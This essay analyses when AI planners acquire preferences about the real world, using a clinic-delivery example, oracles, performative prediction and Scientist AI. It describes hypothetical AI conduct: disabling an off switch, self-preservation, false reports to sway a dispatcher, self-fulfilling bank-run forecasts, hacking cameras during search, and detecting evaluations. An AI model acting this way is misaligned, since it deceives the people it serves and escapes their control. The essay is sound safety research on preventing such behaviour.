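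Suppose a delivery robot will shut down either at noon or in the evening, and can spend time disabling its off switch first:

| Plan | Deliveries if it stops at noon | Deliveries if it stops in the evening | Chance of running until evening | Expected deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only deliver | 2 | 6 | 0.50 | 4.0 |
| Disable the switch, then deliver | 1 | 5 | 0.95 | 4.8 |

An ordinary maximizer would disable the switch. Thornley's agent would ignore the change in probability and consider only that disabling the switch means one fewer delivery no matter when the day ends, so it would leave the switch alone. His proof doesn't guarantee that training will produce such an agent, but it describes a competent planner that violates completeness and is safer as a result.

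## Scores defined over a model and scores defined over the world

The coherence theorems don't specify what a utility function has to be about. A score for "the supplies arrive by noon" could apply to a prediction inside a computer or to an event on a road. Two systems could use the same score S and still maximize different things:

```
over a model:     choose p in P to maximize  Σ_o  M(o | p) × S(o)
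over the world:   choose a in A to maximize  Σ_o  W(o | a) × S(o)
```

The first line is outcome-scored search, where p is a plan somebody could carry out and M is the world model. In the second line, a is something the system itself does, such as printing a report, and W(o | a) is the probability that outcome o then happens in the actual world. Only the second objective includes the actual world, as W. The world affects the first only when developers build M and when somebody carries out the plan.

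Suppose a flood destroys the bridge to the clinic after the developers last updated the model. The planner still gives the bridge route 0.90. This is correct under the first objective, because M hasn't changed, but it is a serious mistake under the second. A system with the second objective would have a reason to check on the bridge.

No program can compute W, so a system with the second objective has to estimate it with a model of its own, and its code may look much like the planner's. The two differ in what they compare. Suppose the dispatcher always accepts advice to use the bridge but usually rejects a road closure and sends the truck down the main road instead. With invented numbers:

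| Output | Score of the plan if someone carries it out | Chance that the dispatcher follows it | Chance that the supplies arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Closure, with an honest report | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.82 |
| Closure, with a false report that the bridge is unsafe | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

The first objective uses the second column, where the two closure reports tie because they contain the same plan. The second objective uses the last column, where the lie ranks first.

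### Chess with and without an off switch

A chess engine's model contains only legal moves, so cutting the power to the opponent's computer is never among the plans it searches. A faster processor lets the engine look further ahead in the same tree of moves, but it doesn't add new kinds of moves to the tree.

AI researcher Steve Omohundro (2008) argued that unless its designers are very careful, a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, try to break into other machines to copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In a talk on the paper, which he published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he explained that a robot that is off plays no more games, so actions that let people turn it off have very low utility by its own values.

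Omohundro's robot has the second objective by definition, because he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions in the world most likely to accomplish its goal. The robot's model includes its own off switch and the people who might use it. He also claimed that almost every sufficiently powerful AI would come to resemble this robot as it learned and improved itself. To do so, a system must be able to choose to change its own software or hardware, which an engine that chooses only among legal moves can't do.

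Developers can also remove an option from the clinic's planner by changing its model. Suppose they delete whatever connects a request to the authorities with the amount of traffic on the main road. The score and the request stay the same:

| Plan | Model with road closures | Model without them |
|---|---|---|
| Main road | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Bridge | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Main road, after asking the authorities to close it | 0.99 | 0.80 |

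The planner now selects the bridge. Its generator may still propose asking the authorities to close the road, but in this model asking has no effect. The planner is safer because its model is less accurate, since the real authorities would still close the road if asked.

### Two senses of "optimizer"

Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, drew a similar distinction in *Two senses of "optimizer"* (2019). In one sense, an optimizer solves a computational problem. For example, a linear program solver finds the largest or smallest value of a linear function under given constraints. In the other sense, an optimizer pushes its environment in a certain direction, as people do. A system can be either one without being the other. If someone connects a linear program solver to an environment arbitrarily, there is no reason to expect its answers to push that environment in a particular direction. A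 simple reinforcement learner that looks up its actions in a table pushes its environment in a particular direction without running an optimization algorithm internally.

Skalse was criticizing a passage about tool AI in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom supposed that software with a sophisticated search might also plan the search itself, including what data to gather and how to use its computing power. He suggested that such a plan might begin with acquiring more computers and eliminating anyone who could interrupt. Skalse replied that Bostrom's argument moves from the first sense to the second without explanation. A program can solve linear programs very quickly without trying to stop people from turning it off, and it may solve them better than a program that does try.

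Several commenters on Skalse's post tried to explain the jump from the first kind of optimizer to the second. One argued that every optimizer of the first kind is already one of the second, because a real solver is a physical machine that acts on a small part of the world. Its influence might grow through side effects or as people gradually gave it more to do. Another commenter replied that an optimizer of the second kind must systematically bring about a certain state of its environment, not just change it. A computer warms the room as it works, but it doesn't steer the room toward any particular temperature.

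In a better attempt, a solver searches for the program that will answer its question soonest. One candidate program might make the computer's circuits emit radio signals, get onto the internet through a nearby router, and steal money to buy faster hardware. If the solver ranks programs by when the answer would actually arrive, this one could rank first. A remedy from the same discussion is to rank programs by a fixed formula that estimates their running time. The formula doesn't account for the new hardware, so the theft wouldn't improve the program's rank. Skalse therefore seems right that a more powerful search isn't enough to produce Bostrom's result. The score also has to depend on what happens outside the computation.

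Planners are harder to classify than linear program solvers. One commenter imagined encoding how the world works as a logical formula and asking an extremely powerful solver for actions that would achieve some goal. The commenter thought this would look like the second kind of optimizer, but leaned towards the first kind when asked about a solver that found the actions without executing them. That seems the better answer if the question is about the solver's objective, though the plan would be just as dangerous to carry out.

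### What a utility function refers to

Researchers working on formal models of agents encountered the same distinction when they tried to define agents that care about the world. They found that the obvious definitions of utility made agents care about something else. In 2011, Daniel Dewey argued that a reinforcement-learning agent will alter its environment to get rewards, whether or not it achieves what its designers intended. As Bill Hibbard summarized it, Dewey's remedy was to give the agent a pool of possible utility functions and let it learn how to weight them from what it observes.

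Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), studied agents that can alter their own inputs. They added a "delusion box" to the environment, a device that replaces what the agent would have observed with whatever the agent specifies. They then asked which of four idealized agents would use it:

| Agent | What gives it utility | Uses the box? |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal among its observations | Yes |
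| Goal-seeking | Observations that count as reaching the goal | Yes |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | Yes |
| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out hypotheses about its environment | Not consistently |

The argument for the first agent takes a few lines. Let D be the probability it gives to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it expects without using the box, where the maximum is 1. Using the box is worth at least D. Not using it is worth at most D × r + (1 − D), and the first figure is larger when:

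```
D > 1 / (2 − r)
```

An agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists. Ring and Orseau argued for most of these results but did not fully prove them. They concluded that all the agents except the knowledge-seeking one are interested only in "some inner value", not in the environment.

Such agents can still be harmful. In the second half of the paper, the environment can also read and overwrite the agent's code. Under some simplifying conditions, the best reinforcement-learning agent then behaves exactly like an agent whose only task is to preserve its own code, because it can collect the maximum reward for as long as its code survives. Its reward is a signal inside the machine, but it acts over many time steps and so has future reward to protect. A planner whose score ends when it delivers a plan has no future reward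 to protect.

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposed a way to keep agents from deluding themselves. The agent first learns a model of its environment from what it does and observes, then computes its utility from the model:

```
u(h) = Σ_z  P(z | h, q) × u_q(h, z)
```

Here h is the agent's history of actions and observations, q is the model it has learned, and z is one possible history of the environment's internal states. The agent's utility depends on what it thinks is happening, including things it can't see. Hibbard compared this to his concern for his dogs. He couldn't see or hear them, but believed they were resting in the kitchen and reasonably happy. He wouldn't want to be deluded about how they were.

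In one of Hibbard's two examples, an environmental variable keeps its value for four time steps and then takes a random one. The agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it correctly predicts the next value. By watching the variable, it can be certain on three steps out of four and guess on the other, for an average of 0.875. If it uses the delusion box to feed itself false observations, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5, so it doesn't use the box. Hibbard acknowledged that two examples don't prove that a broad class of agents would behave this way. He also noted that in a deterministic environment, an agent that has learned an accurate model no longer needs to observe.

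Although this agent computes its utility from a model, its objective is much closer to the second line at the start of this section. It acts on its environment, and its utility function gives it a reason to keep its model accurate. Hibbard wrote that utility would ideally be computed from the state of the actual environment, but this is impossible, so he used a model. He also proved that, under some assumptions, an agent that can rewrite itself will not choose to change its utility function, so its preference would last. To show that a planner has no preferences about the world, developers would therefore have to show that it doesn't choose its outputs for their effects on the world, not just that it computes its score from a model.

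### Competence requires a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that a broad class of capable agents must have a model of the world, so developers can't avoid the problem by building such an agent without one. The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. It also assumes that the agent can reach every state from every other, that the probabilities of moving between states never change, and that there are at least two possible actions.

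The agent in the theorem receives a goal and chooses actions to reach it. A goal may be a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. The theorem doesn't assume a particular architecture or training method, or that the agent satisfies the axioms of expected utility.

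If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, anyone who can query the agent with different goals can recover an estimate of P with this accuracy:

```
error ≤ sqrt( 2 × P × (1 − P) / ((n − 1) × (1 − δ)) )
```

The method is to give the agent either-or goals and see which half it pursues. Suppose someone asks a driving agent to get a truck over the bridge either at most 85 times in 100 attempts or more than 85 times. If the agent pursues "more than 85" but switches to the "at most" half when the number is raised to 95, the chance of getting across is probably between 0.85 and 0.95. For a true probability of 0.90 and δ = 0.1, the theorem guarantees that the estimate is off by at most about 0.14 for goals with 11 steps, and 0.045 for goals with 101.

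Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely on some goals and so didn't meet the theorem's conditions, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models on average. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't observe everything.

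A second theorem covers agents whose goals must come true immediately after their first action. Nobody can recover anything about the transition probabilities from such an agent's behaviour, so it doesn't need a world model. But the theorem doesn't apply to most bounded tasks, because a task with an end point, such as a delivery that ends at noon, can still have dozens of steps.

The results weaken the case for keeping a system safe by limiting what it knows. Drexler suggested that developers could penalize a system for the knowledge it uses, so that it never comes up with a perverse plan. If the theorem also holds in realistic environments, a system that is good at a wide range of multi-step goals must know how actions change its environment, and developers can't remove that knowledge without making the system less competent.

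However, the recovered probabilities describe what would happen after each action without ranking the results, so a world model isn't a preference. In the theorem, whoever gives the agent its task supplies the goal, and the same agent has to do well whether the task is to get the truck across or to keep it off the bridge. Richens and colleagues also point out that they proved only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. By contrast, the coherence theorems assign a utility function to an agent's choices without establishing that the agent knows anything true about its environment.

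### Models without a fixed list of moves

The rules of chess give developers a complete list of moves to put in the model. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, contrasted two systems to explain why specifying a model this completely becomes harder as models grow. Engineers designed most of the environment model in Google's self-driving car of the time, which covered things such as roads, traffic signals and pedestrians. Hibbard wrote that this model "cannot express any action to manipulate or threaten humanity". He then imagined a company whose AI talks to everyone all day and learns how billions of people influence one another. Nobody could design or understand the resulting model, so nobody could build the same kind of detailed safeguards into it.

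There are still good reasons to build broad models. A commenter on *Two senses of "optimizer"* pointed out that an AI asked for a cancer cure is more useful if its model includes the fact that people also want the cure to be painless, affordable and free of side effects. The commenter added that a model this broad is increasingly likely to include the AI itself.

Recent research also makes it harder to edit the model separately from the rest of the system. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) describes a language model that simulates the environments in which AI agents work. The project tried both keeping this world model separate from the agent and combining the two. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that advances in video generation and in models that also produce actions have made it harder to distinguish between predicting the world, simulating it and acting in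 it.

The clinic's developers could delete road closures from a hand-built map, but not easily from a network that had learned about roads, police and drivers from millions of documents. Even if they blocked every plan that mentions a closure, the model could still predict that reporting a gas leak would empty the road.

A broad model makes many more harmful plans available, but it doesn't turn the first objective into the second. With the first objective, a planner might rank the false gas-leak report highest and still do nothing to get someone to make the call.

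### Training on real results

Training could change the objective itself. One commenter on Skalse's post agreed that an optimizer of the first kind generally won't turn itself into the second, but noted that training can change it from outside. The commenter expected many cases where a system starts training as the first kind and later becomes the second. No experiment supported this prediction, but the mechanism is plausible.

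Suppose developers reward the clinic's planner whenever the supplies actually arrive. The reward now depends on W, because it depends on what happens after the planner's output. The first table gives a 0.82 chance of arrival after an honest report about the closure and 0.98 after the false one, so training will strengthen whatever in the network produces the false report, even if no engineer wanted false reports.

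The network might respond by learning to search for outputs that lead to deliveries, which would give it the second objective. Or it might only acquire a habit of writing alarming reports about bridges. Skalse's table-based learner shows that reward can make a system influence the world without any search inside it. The habit would be bad for the clinic, but it probably wouldn't help the network find new ways around a dispatcher who had stopped believing the reports. We couldn't tell from records of past deliveries whether the network had learned the search or the habit.

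Developers could instead use real results only to correct the model. If trucks that take the bridge arrive 85% of the time and M predicts 90%, the developers adjust M but don't reward the planner for the arrivals. The false report then gets the same score as the honest one, because both contain the same plan. The drawback is that the planner can't learn from experience which ways of presenting a plan, including honest ones, help people use it.

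Even then, people can choose between planners based on real results. Suppose a company trains ten versions without rewarding any of them for deliveries, then keeps the one whose customers received the most supplies. The company has selected for effects on the world, though only weakly. Keeping the best of ten applies about 3.3 bits of selection, whereas training that rewards each of a million deliveries can apply far more.

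## Planners whose world model contains the planner

A broad world model may come to include the planner that uses it. The clinic's planner would then predict how the dispatcher reacts to each possible report, as well as how a truck fares on each route. Its search could find reports that influence her, but would favor them for that influence only if the planner's score depends on what happens after she reads the report. The effect is clearest in forecasting, because nobody asks a forecaster to cause anything.

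### A forecast that causes a bank run

Suppose a newspaper publishes an AI's forecast of the chance that customers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank. The developers score the AI only on accuracy, using the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 for a run and 0 for no run. A forecast of 0.10 leaves the chance at 0.10. A forecast of 0.98 causes a panic that makes the chance 0.98. Both forecasts are correct, but their expected squared errors differ:

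```
forecast 0.10:   0.10 × (1 − 0.10)²  +  0.90 × (0 − 0.10)²  =  0.0900
forecast 0.98:   0.98 × (1 − 0.98)²  +  0.02 × (0 − 0.98)²  =  0.0196
```

The harmful forecast scores better because a correct forecast of p has an expected error of p × (1 − p), which is smallest when p is near 0 or 1. This score therefore rewards making events more predictable. A forecast of 0.01 that calmed customers enough to make the true chance 0.01 would score even better.

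The example is adapted from one by Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. They give a formula for the chance of a run after any forecast p:

```
chance of a run = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1) × (p − 0.6) × (p − 0.9)
```

Three forecasts come exactly true under this formula: 0.10, 0.60 and 0.90. We can also use it to score forecasts that don't:

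| Forecast | Chance of a run once published | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.079 |
| 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.090 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.240 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.090 |
| 1.00 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

The forecast that a run is certain gets the best score. It is wrong, but it makes a run so likely that it has a lower expected error than any correct forecast. Scoring forecasts for accuracy can therefore reward inaccurate forecasts as well as harmful ones.

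Whether the first predictor, which publishes 0.98, prefers bank runs depends on which of the three meanings of preference we use. Its search score ranks 0.98 above 0.10, but the score ranks forecasts by accuracy, and a run is only a means to a more accurate forecast. The predictor steers towards whichever result it can make most predictable, not towards runs in particular. If the government guaranteed all deposits, publishing 0.98 would raise the chance of a run only to 0.30, and the expected error of that forecast would jump to about 0.67. A system steering towards a run would look for another way to start one, but this predictor would go back to publishing 0.10. It has no lasting preference for runs either, since a question about the next morning's rainfall gives it no reason to endanger the bank. But it would favour predictable results on each new subject, and this could do harm repeatedly.

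All this assumes that the predictor compares forecasts by what would happen after publication. Oesterheld and colleagues also describe a procedure that instead takes the chance produced by the last forecast as fixed, finds the most accurate forecast for that chance, and repeats. With their formula, a predictor that starts at 0.50 moves to 0.476 and settles at 0.10, while one that starts at 0.70 moves to 0.718 and settles at 0.90. The second predictor still sustains a panic, but only because of where it started, not because a search selected the panic for its score.

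### Scoring rules for forecasts that change their subject

Squared error is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster expects its best score when it reports what it believes. This guarantee assumes that forecasts don't affect events. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that an early paper on such rules, from 1956, stated this assumption explicitly. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, showed that when forecasts do affect events, proper rules can reward manipulation. For example, a forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy goods early, which causes inflation. Chan also constructed a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate in a model that includes audits.

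Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations where only one forecast would come true but a different forecast scores better. When an event has two possible outcomes and the forecaster's influence has a known limit, a suitable rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to the truth. But such a rule has to penalize errors near some probabilities exponentially more than equal errors near others, so a trained predictor might be careless where errors are penalized lightly. The predictor would also still pick either the highest or the lowest of the forecasts that come true, regardless of what the customers would prefer. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrary accuracy.

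Planners face a related problem when users choose between plans based on predictions. Suppose the dispatcher asks for each route's chance of success and takes the route with the higher one. The true chances are 0.60 for the bridge and 0.05 for a mountain track. If the predictor reports both accurately, she takes the bridge, and the expected squared error of the forecast for that route is 0.24. If it reports 0.01 for the bridge and 0.05 for the track, she takes the track, and the expected error falls to 0.0475. The truck never tries the bridge, so nobody discovers that its forecast was false.

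One remedy is for the dispatcher to choose at random, giving every route some chance, so that any of the predictor's forecasts might be tested. But she must then sometimes send the truck down a route she expects to fail. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes making several predictors compete in a zero-sum game. For example, if each of two predictors is rewarded with its own score minus the other's, neither gains from a panic that makes the result equally easy for both to predict.

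### Scoring advice as if the client follows it

In section 25 of his 2019 report, Drexler accepts that an adviser optimized for results will also be optimized to get its advice accepted, and will probably distort costs and risks to do so. He proposes scoring advice by its results on the condition that the client follows it. Suppose that no supplies arrive if the dispatcher ignores the advice:

| Plan | Success if she follows it | Chance that she follows it | Unconditional score | Conditional score |
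|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Unconditional scoring picks B. It also rewards persuasion, since A would win if an alarming report raised its chance of acceptance above 0.70. Conditional scoring picks A, and persuasion does not raise A's score. This leaves the clinic worse off if the dispatcher does ignore A half the time. Offering her several options, as Drexler recommends, would let her choose B if she rejects A.

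The rule works here because the dispatcher's decision reveals nothing about the roads. Suppose instead that the mountain track has a 0.95 chance of success on dry mornings and 0.35 on wet ones, and half of all mornings are wet. The dispatcher can see the weather but the planner can't, and she accepts the track only on dry mornings. The bridge has a 0.80 chance of success in any weather, and she always accepts it.

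| What the score measures | Track | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Success on mornings when she accepts the advice | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Success if she has to follow the advice every morning | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Success from giving the advice, if rejection means no delivery | 0.475 | 0.80 |

Under the first score, the planner picks the track, because her acceptance is evidence of dry weather. This score also brings back a reason to manipulate, since a report that deters all but the most confident dispatchers would raise the success rate among those who accept it. The second score avoids both problems because it measures what would happen if someone carried out the plan regardless of the circumstances. Drexler argues that the expected value of an outcome given an action doesn't depend on the probability of the action. This argument works as a defence against manipulation for the second score, but not always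 for the first.

Even the second score fails if the wording changes how well the plan works. Suppose the driver also reads the report, and a false claim that a patient will die at noon makes him hurry. This raises the route's chance of success from 0.90 to 0.93, so the false report scores higher even though the dispatcher would have accepted the route anyway. Developers could score the plan without its wording and judge the report separately for accuracy. They can't separate a bank-run forecast from its effects this way, because customers react to the number itself.

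### Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, whose score doesn't depend on its readers. After the oracle writes its answer, a random event determines whether anyone will see it. Usually, the system shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero and then shows people the answer. Occasionally, it hides the answer, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure. An automatic process then waits for the result and scores the answer:

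```
reward = I × S(F, o)
```

The oracle receives a reward only if its answer is erased before anyone reads it, and a proper scoring rule then sets the reward by comparing the answer with the quantity in question. The oracle therefore does best by reporting what would happen if nobody read its answer. If the chance of a bank run without any forecast is 0.10, it reports 0.10. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual world because nothing in that world affects the reward.

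Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network in this way to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network's error fell to zero for forecasts that nobody read, but not for those that people read. For example, a company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 after people read a forecast of 6. A forecast of 10.5 would have been correct after people read it.

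People sometimes need a forecast of what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that when people ask about future risks, they want predictions they can prevent from coming true. Its version of the oracle erases answers only in the planner's model, so nobody has to discard real answers. But without real erasures, developers lose a regular way to check whether the model correctly predicts what happens when nobody reads an answer.

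With real erasures, people can ask only questions that the automatic process can settle without using the answer. For example, they can't learn whether a treatment works unless someone tests it during an erasure. They also mustn't ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle might predict the effects of the second one's answer. The restriction is more serious for a planner, because a plan to supply a clinic achieves nothing if nobody reads it, so every unread plan would get the same score.

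The same paper's low-bandwidth oracle is better suited to choosing plans. It can only pick from a short list of answers that people consider safe, and it gets its reward after they act on its choice. For example, it might pick one of several research projects. People would fund that project and another chosen at random, then reward the oracle for the difference in results. This could work well for comparing known plans, but Yudkowsky is concerned with plans that people can't find for themselves, and the list can't include those. The limit on answers also has to cover combined answers, because two oracles that each supply half of a ten-bit answer might together produce a dangerous message that neither could send alone.

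### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a predictor called Scientist AI. One part of it generates causal theories and weights them by their simplicity and how well they explain the data. The other part uses those theories to estimate the probability of an answer to any question, and keeps no memory between questions. Its designers intend it to have no built-in situational awareness and no persistent goals. They count a system as goal-directed if it prefers one outcome to another when all else is equal. By this definition, a chess program that prefers winning is goal-directed, and so is a classifier whose developers give twice as much weight to one category, but a classifier that only learns to fit its observations is not.

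Part of the 2025 safety argument is that every question has one correct probability, so the system has no freedom to choose an answer for its effects. The bank run is a counterexample, because either 0.10 or 0.98 would be correct after publication. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, address this case. Their predictor answers hypothetical questions, such as how likely a run is if the newspaper publishes 0.10, or if it publishes 0.98. Each of these has a single answer given the data and the starting assumptions. A separate program, the scaffold, then looks for a number q that would still be the prediction after publication:

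```
q = Q(run | the newspaper publishes q)
```

Q is the predictor's estimate. If several numbers qualify, the scaffold chooses between them by explicit criteria that people can audit, such as the lowest predicted chance of harm, which would select 0.10 here. If no number qualifies, it can publish one that comes close. A guardrail also compares the predicted log-odds (the logarithm of the odds) of a specified harm with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if it raises them too much. If the chance of a run is 0.10 without a forecast, publishing 0.98 raises the log-odds by about 6.1, while publishing 0.10 leaves them unchanged.

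This predictor can model its own answers, its readers and the consequences. Bengio and colleagues rely on "consequence-invariant" training to prevent it from choosing answers because of their consequences. Developers train it on a fixed set of data and never reward, rank or select a version for what its answers would cause. They may add later observations to the data for a future version, but they may not keep whichever version proved most accurate after release. The same restriction would prevent them from choosing a planner because its customers received the most supplies.

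The paper defines consequence-invariance formally as a kind of symmetry, and illustrates it with a number that moves up or down one step at a time. In this example, forecasting a rise makes a rise more likely. A predictor that meets the condition must treat up and down as mirror images, so it can't use its forecasts to pull the number towards 5 from both sides. It could still pull the number towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which the paper doesn't analyse, and there is no obvious symmetry between a bank run and an ordinary day at the bank.

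Bengio and colleagues also give a bound on how likely training is to go wrong:

```
probability that training produces a dangerous predictor  ≤  C × R
```

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group when untrained, randomly initialized predictors are grouped by their error on the training objective. C limits how much training can increase that share. The paper argues that R is small because causing a difficult harm would take many coordinated false answers, and that C is small because nothing in training favors those answers. The bound follows from the paper's assumptions, but the arguments that R and C are small are informal, and the paper reports no measurements of either. Someone who thinks that training for accuracy tends to produce internal searches with aims of their own will doubt that C is small.

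The design is still mostly a list of requirements. One is to convert the training data into records that distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor treats goals expressed in text as facts to explain and doesn't adopt them. The paper doesn't give a complete method for this. Its guarantees also don't cover agents that people build around the predictor. *AI Safety* (2026) describes a system in which an agent proposes deploying a software patch, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and another layer compares the forecasts with safety thresholds. The combined system could steer the world even if the predictor had no preferences.

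If somebody built Scientist AI and it worked as intended, it would show that a system can predict its own influence accurately without using that influence. This would support Drexler's view that intelligence doesn't imply preferences about the world. It would be weaker evidence about whether ordinary training produces such systems, because the design forbids training on results, a method developers now use widely.

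### What models know about their own situation

Language models learn from text that describes AI systems, their users and the ways people test them, so developers can't easily keep this knowledge out of the models. In July 2026, Bengio and colleagues cited evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour. They also cited research suggesting that systems may be able to detect when they are in training.

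This evidence makes it unsafe to assume that a planner built on a language model has no representation of itself. It doesn't show that current models could choose plans by predicting how their readers will react, because recognizing a test is easier than predicting a particular dispatcher's reaction to each of ten reports.

People can also supply this information after training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* warns that a user could turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do and carrying out the answers, and that feeding it new observations could enable situational awareness. The clinic might do something similar by accident. If each morning's request includes the previous day's advice and what the dispatcher did with it, the planner can work out how she responds to its reports, even if it has no memory of its own.

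This knowledge matters most if developers reward the planner for actual deliveries. A planner that models its readers can work out which report would persuade a dispatcher it has never advised, so it doesn't have to discover through trial and error that alarming reports are persuasive.

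## Actions in the real world while a plan is being sought

In the examples so far, planners have affected the world only through what they report. Many planners also act before they have anything to report, such as by reading a traffic bulletin, renting processors or telephoning somebody. A search-time action is anything a planner does that affects the actual world before it delivers a plan. Rejecting the plan doesn't undo the effects of these actions.

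Here are the main kinds, roughly in order of how much they change:

| Search-time action | What it usually changes |
|---|---|
| Computing on hardware the planner already has | Electricity use and heat |
| Reading stored documents | Little more than computing does |
| Reading live sources | Load and records on other people's servers |
| Questioning people | What they believe, and sometimes what they do next |
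| Running experiments | Whatever the experiment is on |
| Getting more computers, accounts or permissions | What other people can use or keep private |

Planning usually comes before acting, but sometimes the search for a plan requires actions to gather information. Testing a few drops of river water changes almost nothing, but asking a bank's customers whether they would leave their money there in a crisis might cause a bank run.

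A search wholly inside a simulator stays in the first two rows. The clinic's planner could close the main road ten thousand times in a simulated city without delaying anyone. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) explains why this matters for the mathematics of search. In a bandit problem, every trial is an action with real consequences. A simulated trial usually takes the same amount of computation whether the simulated action would be wonderful or disastrous, so a planner can explore terrible plans. But a simulator can't show whether the real bridge is open this morning.

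### What it is worth to check the bridge

The bridge route has had a 0.90 chance of success since the first example. Suppose this is because the bridge is open with probability 0.9, and the route always succeeds when it is open. The main road still succeeds with probability 0.80. The planner can choose a route blind, or check the bridge first and fall back on the main road:

```
choose blind:         max(0.90, 0.80)            = 0.90
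check, then choose:   0.9 × 1.00  +  0.1 × 0.80  = 0.98
value of checking:    0.98 − 0.90                = 0.08
```

Most checks are less reliable than this. Let r be the chance that a check gives the right answer, whether the bridge is open or closed. If r is above about 0.69, the planner should act on the answer, and its expected score is 0.72 + 0.26 × r. A check with an r of 0.60 is worthless because neither answer should change the planner's choice to take the bridge.

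With invented figures for r, we can compare some ways of checking:

| Way of checking | r | Expected score | With 0.02 deducted for unauthorized access |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| Read yesterday's bulletin | 0.80 | 0.928 | 0.928 |
| Phone the bridge office | 0.95 | 0.967 | 0.967 |
| Break into the bridge's cameras | 1.00 | 0.980 | 0.960 |

If the score counts only arrival, breaking into the cameras comes first. The plan that follows will probably be "take the bridge", and a dispatcher who reads it will find nothing wrong, because reading a plan doesn't reveal how the planner found it.

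The calculation also treats changing the world the same as learning about it. Suppose that, while still searching, the planner asks the authorities to close the main road to other traffic, and they agree. It can then return the plan "take the main road", which now has a 0.99 chance of success, higher than anything it could achieve by checking the bridge. The dispatcher would have rejected a plan to close the road, but the road is already closed when she reads this one. Developers could remove the incentive by valuing each inquiry as if it left the roads unchanged. The request to the authorities would then have no value, but breaking into the cameras would still have a value of 0.08 unless the developers also penalized it.

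None of this applies to a planner whose developers wrote a fixed rule, such as "consult the traffic service once, then search". The incentive arises only if something selects the actions taken during the search for their effect on the final score. If the planner itself selects them this way, it has a preference in the second sense while it is searching. For example, a planner that redials when the bridge office is busy is steering the actual world, in a small way, towards its call being answered.

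People can often get the same benefit without letting the planner act. The planner can return a plan that tells the dispatcher to phone the bridge office before leaving, take the bridge if it is open, and otherwise take the main road. The dispatcher then makes the call, and the plan also scores 0.98 if the office is as reliable as in the first calculation. Karnofsky likewise left data collection to people. This approach gets harder when the planner needs many answers and each determines the next question, as in Soares's example of twelve experiments in a row. People then have to keep relaying questions and answers, and they may be tempted to let the planner ask for itself.

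### The value of computation

Researchers have studied this kind of calculation since the 1960s, mostly for planners that can only compute while they search. Hay and colleagues trace it to early work on the value of information and to the statistician I. J. Good, who proposed in 1968 that a chess program could use it to decide which moves to examine. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed the idea and applied it to a program that plays the board game Othello. Their work includes *Principles of metareasoning* (1991), where metareasoning means reasoning about what to think about and for how long.

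*Learning to select computations* (2017) restates Russell and Wefald's definition of the value of a computation as the expected improvement in the planner's decision if it performs the computation and continues optimally, minus the cost of computing. When no computation has a positive value, the planner should stop and act. If checking the bridge were a computation with a cost of c, its value would be 0.08 − c.

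This gives a limit on how long a planner should search. Hay and colleagues prove that if each computation costs c, the best possible searcher performs on average no more than this many:

```
average number of computations  ≤  value of perfect information / c
```

Perfect information is worth 0.08 in the clinic example, so the limit is 8 computations if each one lowers the planner's score by 0.01, and 80 if each lowers it by 0.001. If somebody else pays for the electricity and each computation lowers the score by only a millionth, the limit rises to 80,000. If computations don't lower the score at all, there is no limit. The same arithmetic underlies Minsky's chess machine and Drexler's proposal to subtract resource use from the score.

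Even with a penalty for searching, the limit holds only on average. Hay and colleagues describe a case in which the best searcher can occasionally incur a total penalty greater than the decision is worth, because its tests keep giving balanced results and a further test still looks worthwhile after each one. A deadline or total budget would stop the search regardless.

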